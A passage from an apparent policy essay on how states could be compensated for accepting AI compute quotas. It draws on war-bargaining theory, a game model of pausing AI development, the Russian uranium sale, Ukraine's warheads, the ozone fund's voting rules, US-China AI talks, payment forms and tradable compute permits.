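| | Larger state, millions | Smaller state, millions | Smaller state's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | 6 | 37.5% |
| Quotas of 8 and 2 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
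| Both halve their compute | 5 | 3 | 37.5% |
| No agreement, larger state doubles | 20 | 6 | 23% |
| Quotas of 3.3 and 2 | 3.3 | 2 | 37.5% |

Under quotas of 8 million and 2 million H100-equivalents, the smaller state gives up 4 million. At December's scarcity rent of $13,400 each, a payment of $53.6 billion a year would replace the lost income, but the state's chance of winning would still fall from 37.5 to 20 per cent.

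That matters even if nobody fights, because each side knows roughly what it could gain by force and bargains accordingly. Suppose the two states compete over territory, trade and influence worth $400 billion a year, and divide them in proportion to each side's chance of winning a war. The smaller state's share then falls from $150 billion to $80 billion. It would need another $70 billion a year to make up the loss, which is more than the payment for its chips. No auditor could check the $400 billion figure, and a government that thought its country's survival was at stake might refuse any sum.

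The military loss also bears little relation to the compute a state forgoes. If both states halve their compute, the smaller one gives up 3 million H100-equivalents but is no weaker relative to the larger one. If the larger one doubles its compute, the smaller one gives up nothing but falls behind almost as much as it would under the quotas. Paying per chip would overcompensate the smaller state for its military loss in the first case and undercompensate it in the second.

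The larger state could restore the balance by accepting a quota of 3.3 million instead of 8 million. Fearon (1995) notes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that European powers once made deals of this kind, which they called "compensation". When one state gained territory, the others expected to gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it before it grew stronger. These states compensated each other in power, as the larger state would by accepting a lower quota.

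Military strength depends on much more than compute. A state whose nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack may not need to match its rival's compute, unless the rival's AI becomes good enough to find its submarines. The example probably overstates the loss for such a state and understates it for one with no other means of defence.

### What money can settle, and what it can't

Fearon's article starts from the puzzle that wars happen even though fighting harms both sides, which means there should nearly always be a deal that both prefer. Suppose two states are in dispute over $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

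Money makes deals between states easier because they can use it to divide things that are otherwise hard to divide. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Paying a country to accept a compute quota might seem like a similar purchase.

Money may not be enough to buy a concession that changes who would win the next dispute. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the islands would have helped him press them for more. The two countries went to war that winter. A higher price for the islands would not have removed Finland's fear, because Stalin had no way to commit himself to making no further demands.

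Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In the example, the larger state could promise the extra $70 billion a year. But once the smaller state had cut its compute, the larger one could stop paying, and the smaller one would have only a one-in-five chance of winning if it fought. Because both governments can foresee this, the smaller state may refuse a deal that would benefit both if they could enforce it.

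Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a breakdown. If both states care almost as much about the future as the present, the weakening state prefers to fight now when:

*Fall in its chance of winning × share of the prize that survives a war > share that a war destroys*

In Powell's model, a state can prevent its decline only by fighting. If a war would destroy a tenth of what the states are fighting over, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough to make the declining state fight. The smaller state's fall of 17.5 points exceeds that threshold, but it would not be enough if a war would destroy a fifth, because the fall would then have to exceed 25 points. A state offered a quota can prevent the decline by refusing, so a smaller shift might be enough to make it refuse.

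The larger state could instead pay everything in advance, which at a discount rate of 10 per cent would mean paying $700 billion today instead of $70 billion a year forever. But once paid, the smaller state would have a reason to break its quota, so the commitment problem would shift from the larger state to the smaller one.

Smaller steps might work better. In a draft paper, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), Fearon models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where the territory each holds affects its chance of winning a later war. They avoid war if that chance changes smoothly with territory, because one state can always ask for a piece small enough that the other would rather give it up than fight. War is possible if a small piece, such as a foothold on the far side of a river, changes that chance a lot. Even without war, the weaker state may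 gradually lose nearly everything if each piece of territory adds a lot to military strength.

Negotiators could similarly lower a compute quota in stages and pay for each reduction. Staged payments would be less useful if a cluster above a certain size could train a system that would decide a conflict, because one reduction would eventually cross that threshold. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists.

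States could still bargain over an AI system powerful enough to decide conflicts, even if it can't be shared. Powell argues that states disputing something indivisible could draw lots, with the same odds as a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. The loser would then have to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

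### Would both sides be safer anyway?

There is a good argument that states should receive no payment for the military value of the compute they forgo. If two rival states limit their compute and keep the ratio between them the same, neither falls behind, and both become safer and save the cost of racing. A state that gains security from the agreement has no military loss to compensate.

The economist Li Gan models this argument as a simple game in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Two countries each decide whether to pause the development of more capable AI. Each scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, it scores 3.2 and the country that paused scores 0.6. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, with 0.9 coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs. The countries could spend part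 of that gain on inspections.

The result depends on Gan's assumption that the two countries would share control of the future equally, whether they raced or paused. That assumption suits an agreement that freezes the existing balance, but the quotas of 8 and 2 million would change that balance. Gan also values full control at 4 and everything else a country keeps by surviving at 1, and writes that no evidence guides either number. The model shows how military value affects an agreement, but negotiators can't use it to estimate how large that value is.

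### Twelve months to catch up

Gan's model is more informative about time. In the model, a country six months behind the leader in AI takes 12 months to catch up if the leader stops, because the follower's progress slows as the gap closes. At first it makes 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, but as it catches up it has less left to learn and has to rely on its own slower research.

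If the follower's own research proceeds at a steady speed, the calculation is:

*Months to catch up = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and *u* is how much faster the follower initially progresses by learning than by its own research. With *u* at 3.9 and *δ* at about 13 per cent, the answer is 12 months. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, gives the same figure with slightly different values.

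A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, even if it learned nothing from the leader. It needs less than six months because it has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress.

Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so neither is a finding. The gap is at least plausible, since Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The 12-month figure has no similar check. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast.

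Compute keeps growing during Gan's pause, although the models do not improve. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and needs less time. The table shows how many months it would need.

| Start of the secret project | Follower with less compute than the leader | Follower with equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| After 12 months | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| After 24 months | 5.7 | 1.2 |

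The leader has to discover the project and restart its own research within that time. As the time shrinks, the leader needs more intensive inspections, which eventually cost more than the agreement is worth. With Gan's numbers, this happens after 18.9 months for the follower with less compute. For the one with equal compute, the agreement can't work even at the start. In the first case, the agreement lasts 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, and 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

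A compute quota could remove the cause of this problem. If it stopped both countries' compute from growing, and neither hid any chips, a secret project would gain nothing by waiting. Gan's results also suggest that slowing the follower's own research by a quarter gives the leader another 1.5 months. Under the square-root assumption, that takes a 44 per cent cut in the follower's research compute. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader gives 2.9 months, so the leader might do better to guard its secrets than to pay for the cut.

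A 1.5-month lead has no market price. A government that expected a short lead to decide a war would pay a great deal for it, while others might pay almost nothing. Gan's simulation offers some support for the lower value. If the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader simply waits, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader still reaches the simulation's final milestone first, 3.6 months after restarting. The follower's lead is therefore valuable only if the follower can use it before then.

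Payments could still help when the two countries have unequal prospects. If the leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race, the follower gains less from pausing and is more tempted to cheat, and the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. Gan's game has no payments, but suppose the leader pays the follower 0.12, or 3 per cent of the value of full control, once both have completed the pause without cheating. The two countries then gain equally from the agreement, and it lasts about 11 months. A fairly small payment can therefore make a difference if the follower believes the leader will pay.

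The follower's main protection against non-payment would be a threat to restart its own programme, but that threat may not be believable if racing is very dangerous. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach in the first six months. An unpaid follower might make the same choice.

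### Russia's bomb uranium

States have sold strategic material before. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russian plants diluted it into fuel for American power stations, and that fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity for nearly two decades.

The Americans first offered to pay what they would save, mainly on electricity, by enriching less uranium themselves. In *Energy from Bombs*, Timbie (2004), a State Department adviser, reports that the two sides settled on $82.10 per separative work unit, a measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. That covered about two-thirds of the fuel's value. The rest was the value of the natural uranium that a power company would otherwise have had to supply.

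Russia supplied 5.5 million of these units a year from 30 tonnes of bomb uranium. They cost about $450 million at the 1993 price, and the natural uranium brings the total to roughly $680 million, or $23,000 per kilogram of bomb uranium. At that rate, 500 tonnes would cost $11.3 billion, or about $600,000 per warhead. Officials at the time expected a total of $12 billion.

Prices later changed with the market. *Looking Back*, by the former Russian officials Pavlov and Rybachenkov, estimates that Russia earned up to $17 billion. *Megatons to Megawatts*, by Centrus, the American buyer's successor, puts the programme at $8 billion, probably because the buyer paid only for the enrichment.

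All these prices are for reactor fuel, so a power station would have paid the same for uranium from a mine. Nationalist members of the Russian parliament complained in 1999 that the price was a tenth of what it should have been and that the sale weakened the country's defences. Rybachenkov, who represented the foreign ministry at the hearing, replied that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes, by Western estimates. The United States had about the same amount. He was arguing that Russia had so much left that the uranium it sold had little military value to it, so there was nothing more to pay for.

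Russia had trouble collecting even the commercial value. American uranium producers had complained about cheap Soviet imports, and trade rules kept Russia from selling the natural uranium in the United States. For several years Russia delivered fuel and received prompt payment for only two-thirds of it. Deliveries stopped for more than six months before the two governments resolved the problem in 1999.

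A compute agreement could not easily copy the uranium sale. Diluting the uranium made it useless for bombs but left it valuable as fuel, and nobody can alter a chip so that it loses its military use but keeps its commercial value. If the smaller state in the example sold a million of its 6 million H100-equivalents to the larger one, its chance of winning would fall from 37.5 to 31 per cent. Destroying them instead would leave it at 33 per cent, because the larger state would not gain the capability that the smaller one gave up.

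### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, including about 1,900 strategic warheads. In January 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling, but it wanted payment for the uranium inside.

Russia compensated Ukraine for its warheads with reactor fuel. Under the *Trilateral Statement* (1994), signed by the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents, Ukraine would receive fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium within ten months and hand over at least 200 warheads in the same period. At the prices in the Russian-American contract, that fuel was worth about $75 million, or at most $375,000 per warhead. The United States initially advanced Russia $60 million, later raised the total to $160 million, and recovered the money from later uranium deliveries. The full advance was only $84,000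 for each of the 1,900 warheads, so it probably financed just part of the fuel.

The fuel compensated Ukraine for what Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* calls the "economic value" of the uranium. The agreement dealt with the loss of the weapons separately, through security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Ivan Zayetz, the head of a parliamentary opposition group, said the president had "shamefully surrendered" to American and Russian pressure, according to Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*.

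Russia, one of the states that gave the assurances, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It is uncertain whether the warheads would have protected Ukraine, since Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. But the assurances meant to replace their military value failed, while the fuel arrived more or less as agreed. Neither case provides a price for military value, because Russia sold uranium it could spare and Ukraine received a promise instead of money.

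### Cash in a rival's treasury

A donor to the ozone fund has little reason to worry about what a foam factory does with its grant, but a state that pays a military rival has good reason to worry about how the rival uses the money. A government that receives money for one purpose can spend what it saves on another. If the smaller state in the example put a fifth of its $53.6 billion into weapons, its rival would be paying for almost $11 billion of them a year.

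Restricting the payment to peaceful uses may do little to keep it from funding weapons. A government that already spends $50 billion a year on hospitals and receives another $10 billion restricted to hospitals can cut its own hospital budget by $10 billion and buy missiles with the savings. Its accounts would still show that the whole grant went to hospitals. But if the government would have spent only $2 billion on flood defences, a $10 billion grant for flood defences frees at most $2 billion for other uses.

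The United States accepted this risk with the uranium. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that about $13 billion went directly to the Russian treasury, and in 1999 the sales brought in almost 3 per cent of Russia's federal revenue. Some of the money paid for safer reactors, cleaning up contaminated land and converting weapons factories to civilian work. These figures don't show how much Russia would have spent on those things anyway.

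The United States had an unusual reason to accept the payments to Russia, because it was more worried about a collapsing Russia than a strong one. According to The Moscow Times (2013), the deal brought cash and jobs to Russia's nuclear industry when many people feared what its impoverished scientists might do. Governments that limit AI because they fear each other's strength would probably be much less comfortable with a large cash transfer.

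Payment in kind helps only if the recipient would not have bought the same thing. Ukraine could not make a bomb from reactor fuel, but it could spend the money it saved on fuel elsewhere. American aid for dismantling missiles and their silos was harder to divert, because Ukraine would probably not have spent much on that itself. The United States promised it at least $175 million of such aid, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1994).

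For compute, the equivalent would be to pay for inspectors and for dismantling clusters. A rival could turn little of that money into weapons. But the money would cover only the cost of complying and would not make up for the $70 billion a year the smaller state lost by becoming weaker.

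## Who would pay, who would be paid and on what terms

A compute fund would pay two different kinds of country. Most countries have few AI chips, would give up little under a quota and mainly want access to compute elsewhere. A rival power such as China would give up a great deal, and much of the money would have to come from its main competitor, the United States. The ozone fund's rules could work for the first group with modest changes, but they are based on the assumption that no single payment matters very much to either side.

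### How large each claim would be

A country can draw on the ozone fund only if its use of ozone-depleting substances per person is below a limit. A similar limit on compute per person would put China in the same group as the poorest states. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or about two per thousand people, while the United States has about 35 per thousand. But China could forgo thousands of times as much compute as most other countries in that group.

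If 100 small states each accepted a quota of 1,000 H100-equivalents instead of the 2,000 they would otherwise have had, they would together forgo 100,000. They would lose between $310 million and $1.3 billion a year at the scarcity rents for April and December 2026, which were $3,100 and $13,400 a year for each H100-equivalent. The ozone fund's new budget is about $230 million a year, so donors would have to pay more than they do now, but not vastly more.

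Each of these states would receive between $3 million and $13 million a year. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, renting a thousand H100s costs $24 million a year, so the payment would replace at most slightly more than half of the lost compute. The formula deducts the price of the chips, which is fair to a country that had the money and can now spend it on something else. The payment is much less useful to a government that had hoped to attract a foreign investor.

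Access would suit that government better, but renting all 100,000 H100-equivalents for the small states would cost donors $2.4 billion a year, two to eight times as much as the compensation, and the chips would have to fit within some state's quota. A country that never planned to buy chips has forgone nothing, so the incremental-cost method would give it neither money nor access. Donors might still offer it access to persuade it to join, but that would not be compensation for a loss.

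In the earlier three-year example, China's claim was between $3.7 billion and $437 billion, or $1.2 billion to $146 billion a year, depending on the baseline and the rent. The lower claim based on trend growth was about $34 billion a year. These figures include no compensation for military weakness.

China is also rich enough to be a donor. If a compute fund charged it a fifth of a $34 billion payment, China would contribute about $7 billion and other countries would pay it the remaining $27 billion. South Korea went further under the ozone treaty by agreeing not to draw on that treaty's fund at all, but the treaty did not require it to fall behind a military rival.

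### Fourteen seats

The ozone fund's Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from donor countries. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, each group picks its own members and the chair alternates between the groups every year. Of the developing countries' seven seats, two go to Africa, two to Asia and the Pacific, and two to Latin America and the Caribbean. The seventh rotates among the regions, including Eastern Europe and Central Asia.

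The members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. When everyone votes, that means at least ten votes in favour, with four or more from each side. Four donors or four recipients can therefore block a grant, but no country can do so alone. The committee could approve a grant that the United States opposed if four other donors and six recipients voted for it. Funds like this very rarely vote, according to EIA's *Dedicated Multilateral Fund*, a briefing for negotiators of a plastics treaty, but the possibility of a vote pushes members towards consensus.

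The United States has accepted the possibility of being outvoted by smaller donors while paying a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It would be very unlikely to accept it for a payment to China roughly a thousand times as large. China, in turn, would not let other recipients decide how much it is paid to forgo compute. Each would probably demand a veto, and the other twelve members could then do little until the two agreed.

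The Global Environment Facility's voting rule protects large donors better. EIA explains that a decision put to a formal vote there needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating countries and of donors supplying 60 per cent of the contributions. A donor that supplied more than 40 per cent of the money could block any decision by itself. That would reassure the United States if it paid most of the bill, but China could block a decision only if more than 40 per cent of the members sided with it.

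A committee of payers and recipients would also leave out countries that are neither. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage over the chip industry. He expects them to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the industry's profits. A worldwide quota would cut their exports, and unlike the makers of CFCs, they would have no substitute to sell. They might reasonably ask for compensation too, but the ozone fund's structure does not provide for it.

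### Contributions, agencies and instalments

If the ozone fund's cap of 22 per cent for any one donor applied to a payment of $34 billion a year, the United States would pay $7.4 billion and other donors more than $26 billion. Japan and the European countries might ask why they should pay over three-quarters of the cost of a limit that benefited American security most. Without the cap, the payment would look even more like an American subsidy to China.

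Under the fund's terms of reference (the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IX*), a donor can meet up to a fifth of its contribution by carrying out projects directly with a developing country, and in certain circumstances it can contribute in kind. A compute fund could use both rules to give small states access to compute. If an American company gave an African university time on its chips, the United States might count that towards its contribution. The committee would need to decide what the access was worth, because a donor would prefer to count it at the advertised price even if it cost much less to provide.

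The fund makes no commitments before contributions arrive, and its chief officer can cut spending if money runs short. These rules keep the fund solvent by leaving recipients with the risk of a shortfall. China's 1999 CFC agreement ran for ten years, but donors negotiated the fund's budget only three years at a time. A state that accepted a ten-year compute quota would likewise depend on at least three budgets that donors had not yet agreed.

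International agencies carry out most of the work. The original terms made UNEP responsible for research and data, the UN Development Programme for feasibility studies and the World Bank for managing project finance. The recipient's government has to consent to each project. This arrangement would suit a shared data centre for small states quite well, since the World Bank could pay for it much as it pays for new equipment in a foam plant.

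Agencies would find it harder to work in a rival's data centres than in foam plants, because an engineer who inspects a large cluster may learn much more of military value. Friedman argues that monitoring can never remove the need for trust, because each side must still believe the declared baselines and trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Inspectors would also need legal protection. The Green Climate Fund has no link to the UN or the World Bank that would give its staff immunity everywhere, so it has had to negotiate immunity country by country, which EIA reports delayed its work.

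The ozone fund releases each instalment after checking the previous results. The check's margin of error has to be smaller than the cut it is meant to confirm. For compute the error might be larger, since the smuggled chips in the earlier example outnumbered the 400,000 H100-equivalents that China would forgo each year.

### American money for China

American politicians already object to paying China through the ozone fund. When the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022, it declared in its resolution that China "is not a developing country" and that the United Nations should stop treating it as one, according to the text on govinfo. Senator Sullivan's *Sullivan, Barrasso Introduce Bill to End China's Unfair Advantage* puts the American contribution at nearly $1 billion and China's receipts at nearly $1.4 billion. He also complains that China has until 2045 to cut HFCs by 80 per cent,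 while the United States must cut them by 85 per cent by 2036.

The United States has supplied about a fifth of the fund's contributions, so its share of China's $1.4 billion would be less than $300 million over three decades. The objection has persisted anyway. Senator Barrasso, promoting a later bill to end China's status, called the payments "handouts from American taxpayers".

When American diplomats raised China's status with the other members, China protested against even discussing it, according to *Forcing the UN's Hand on China* from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The members then agreed a record budget for the fund anyway. The State Department had never raised the issue until the Senate made it do so, which suggests that the officials who ran the programme thought the payments worth making.

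In July 2025 House Republicans proposed ending all American funding for the Protocol in the 2026 fiscal year, according to *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs* (Davidson, 2025). The House also passed $9 billion in cuts to money already approved, including tens of millions of dollars connected with the treaty, according to E&E News' *Congress puts Montreal Protocol funding on the chopping block*. The United States was still taking part a year later, when its delegates were arguing over the fund's next budget. But other donors could not be sure of American money, even for a treaty that nearly everyone regards as a success.

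A direct payment to China would also face an obstacle in Congress. A spending bill that the House debated in 2026 prohibits funds to the Chinese government and the Communist Party, and bars lending to China through the multilateral development banks, according to a floor statement on govinfo. Paying even the smallest claim in the earlier example, $1.2 billion a year, would give China nearly as much each year as it has received from the ozone fund in total. Congress would have to approve the payments repeatedly, and a single vote against them could end them.

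Congress might pay. Ozone money competes with other foreign aid, but a limit on a rival's AI would protect the United States, and legislators often spend far more on defence than on aid. They accepted the purchase of uranium from Russian nuclear weapons, but that deal gave the United States fuel it could sell, and most of the cost never depended on a yearly vote for foreign aid. Paying China not to buy chips would give the United States nothing to resell.

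### Three summits and no quota

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. They signed nothing on AI in Beijing in May, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

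After Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical announcements. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

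These are useful steps, but none of them requires either country to give up any chips. The United States had also tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, trying to hold down China's compute without paying for it. As long as American officials think that works, they have little reason to pay China for restraint. The case for payment would be stronger if the controls failed, or if American officials wanted to limit their own companies' compute and needed China to accept a limit too.

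The Shenzhen talks did suggest another way to pay, which is through trade concessions. BigGo Finance reports that the talks covered roughly $60 billion in tariff reductions and an extension of the two countries' trade truce. Trade concessions would not require Congress to vote money for China, and they cost the United States less than they appear to because American buyers benefit from cheaper imports. The United States could restore the tariffs if China broke its quota, and China could raise its own if the United States restored them without cause. But tariffs are already a bargaining tool in many other disputes, so China might lose its payment because of an unrelated disagreement, such as one over soybeans.

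### Cash, escrow or access

Suppose a state accepts a ten-year quota in return for $10 billion at the end of each year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the ten payments are worth $61 billion at the start. The payer could hand over the $61 billion at once, pay $10 billion a year, or put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the recipient has earned it. The payer could also provide access to compute or AI models instead of money. The table compares what happens under these options if one side breaks the agreement after three years, or if compute becomes more expensive.

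| Form of payment | Recipient leaves | Payer stops | Rents rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum of $61 billion | It keeps $49 billion that it has not earned | Too late to stop | Recipient gains more by leaving |
| $10 billion a year | Payments end | Recipient may lose one year's payment | Recipient wants a higher price |
| Escrow, filled one year ahead | Unearned money goes back to the payer | Recipient finds out before the next year starts | Next deposit has to be larger |
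| Access to compute or models | Payer switches off access | Recipient has neither access nor its own chips | Access keeps its value but costs more to provide |

A lump sum would protect the recipient from a change of government in the payer's country, but the payer would bear nearly all the other risks. According to Friedman, Plan A's designers put the chance that their agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years at about 48 per cent. If collapse were equally likely in every year, a payer that spent $61 billion up front would on average buy restraint worth only $46 billion.

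Yearly payments shorten the gap between compliance and payment, but the recipient still has to obey the quota for a year before it receives anything. Escrow removes most of the risk that it won't be paid. If the payer has not deposited $10 billion by the end of December, the recipient can leave in January rather than comply for a year unpaid. Similarly, the ozone fund's committee can commit contributions only after they arrive.

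Someone would have to hold the money where neither government could seize it. UNEP acts as treasurer for the ozone fund, and the World Bank holds the money for the Global Environment Facility. China might object to the World Bank because the United States is its largest shareholder. Holding the money in escrow also could not compensate a recipient for falling behind militarily while it kept to the agreement.

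The payer could also make leaving more expensive by holding back part of each payment. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes a similar idea for companies, in which an AI developer would pay a deposit before training a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. If a compute fund held back a fifth of each year's $10 billion until the quota ended, a state that left after five years would forfeit $10 billion. The payer would then stand to gain $10 billion by accusing the recipient of cheating, so the two sides would need a judge they both trusted.

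A payment linked to the scarcity rent would track the recipient's loss as prices moved, but one set at $10 billion in April 2026 would have reached $43 billion by December. Negotiators could set a minimum of $5 billion and a maximum of $20 billion so that both sides could plan their budgets. The recipient would then again be underpaid when compute was most valuable, which is also when it would gain most from leaving the agreement.

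Access measured in chip-hours avoids this problem because the amount of compute stays the same whatever its price. It would suit small states, which could use the compute for research or public services, but they would become dependent on the provider. A state that had relied on foreign chips for five years might need several more to build its own data centres if the provider cut it off. The provider could not take back a downloaded model, which would make it safer for the recipient but would leave the provider with one less way to enforce the quota.

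Compensating a rival with compute makes little sense if the agreement aims to limit that rival's compute. Lending China a million H100-equivalents would replace the million it had agreed not to buy. The exchange could work only if the agreement restricted how China used the borrowed chips, for example by allowing supervised medical research but not the training of advanced models. Chinese officials have already discouraged companies from importing American chips that Washington was willing to sell, so they would probably value compute under American supervision even less.

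### Permits that states could trade

The ozone fund's costs are negotiated, but a market in permits could set a price without negotiation. Under a cap-and-trade system, an authority fixes the total amount of an activity, divides it into permits and lets holders trade them. Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system for AI companies to reduce wasted computation and help smaller firms and universities compete. They do not propose it as a limit on states or on dangerous AI, but the same mechanism could divide a worldwide compute quota.

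One way to hand out permits is to base them on each holder's past use, which economists call grandfathering:

*Permits = γ × past use*

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the cut. In the earlier example, two states would have had 10 million and 6 million H100-equivalents, and the agreement limits them to 10 million together. Applying the formula to those baselines gives a *γ* of 0.625, so the larger state receives 6.25 million permits and the smaller one 3.75 million.

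Suppose the smaller state sells 1.75 million of its permits at $13,400 each per year. It earns $23.5 billion a year, and the two states end up with the same quotas as before, 8 million and 2 million. Under the ozone method, it would have received $53.6 billion for giving up 4 million H100-equivalents. With permits, it makes the first 2.25 million of that cut unpaid, as its share of the common effort, and the larger state pays only for the extra compute it wants to keep.

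The two sides can still argue about who gets the permits, even though no committee has to estimate the smaller state's loss per chip. If each received 5 million, the smaller state could sell 3 million for $40.2 billion and keep 2 million. Every extra million permits would be worth $13.4 billion a year, so a state would bargain as hard over its allocation as it would have over a payment.

The market price could also be unreliable. With one large buyer and one large seller, the price would be set by negotiation. Letting companies trade directly would bring in many more buyers and sellers, but the companies would ignore the effect on national security. In the example, the sale cuts the smaller state's share of the combined compute from 37.5 per cent to 20 per cent. Its government would want the right to refuse a sale like that, and the more sales governments blocked, the less reliable the market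 price would be.

Benchmarking, another way to hand out permits, would weaken the limit. It gives a company permits according to how much it produces and how efficiently firms in its industry ought to produce it. Bornstein and Bedi note that carbon markets commonly use this method and let a company's output grow freely, partly to keep companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. An AI company that served twice as many users could therefore receive twice as many permits. This would not hold the world's compute to a fixed total, though it might be sensible if the aim is efficiency.

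Auctioning some permits could help fund the payments. If the agreement gave away nine-tenths of the 10 million permits and auctioned the rest at $13,400 each, it would raise $13.4 billion a year, about ten times the highest estimate of what the 100 small states would lose. The money would come from users of compute, so legislatures would not have to find it in their aid budgets. However, most of those users would be American companies, and Congress might regard the auction as a foreign tax. The auction would also raise less than half of the $34 billion that China could claim.

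### Who settles disagreements

An agreement that involves payments needs a way to decide whether a state has broken it. Plan A has been criticised for leaving this out. It describes in detail how the United States and China would track each other's chips, and how each could destroy the other's data centres if the deal failed. Friedman notes that, to make this possible, the plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. He warns that such exposed and valuable sites might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis.

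*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone resorts to the destruction option. In the scenario's 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The essay objects that governments sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, and cites the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example of what they expect instead.

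One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had made the right choice. The author argued that open research and the mutual threat to compute would be better than the present situation even without formal procedures, and said the team would gladly adopt a better system if someone designed one. The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from joining, because American leaders would foresee that China might destroy both sides' compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for instance if its own economy depended less on chips.

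The critic has the stronger argument on payments. A government might accept vague rules about future research, but a fund cannot release $10 billion without deciding whether the recipient kept to its quota. The ozone fund's double majority shows that donors and recipients can share such decisions for decades, but it does not solve the problem the essay identifies, that Beijing would tend to reject any tie-breaker Washington accepted. An independent panel could at least rule on narrow questions, such as whether a particular cluster counts towards a quota, while the two governments kept control of the quota itself.

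Friedman sees a deeper difficulty in Plan A's terms. To attract China, the plan offers access to algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to grant. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Money could narrow that gap only if one side valued the payment more than its position. He recommends small obligations at first that either side can reverse, outside help in resolving disputes, and a notice period for leaving. He also suggests relaxing export controls in return for compliance, which would compensate China without a fund.
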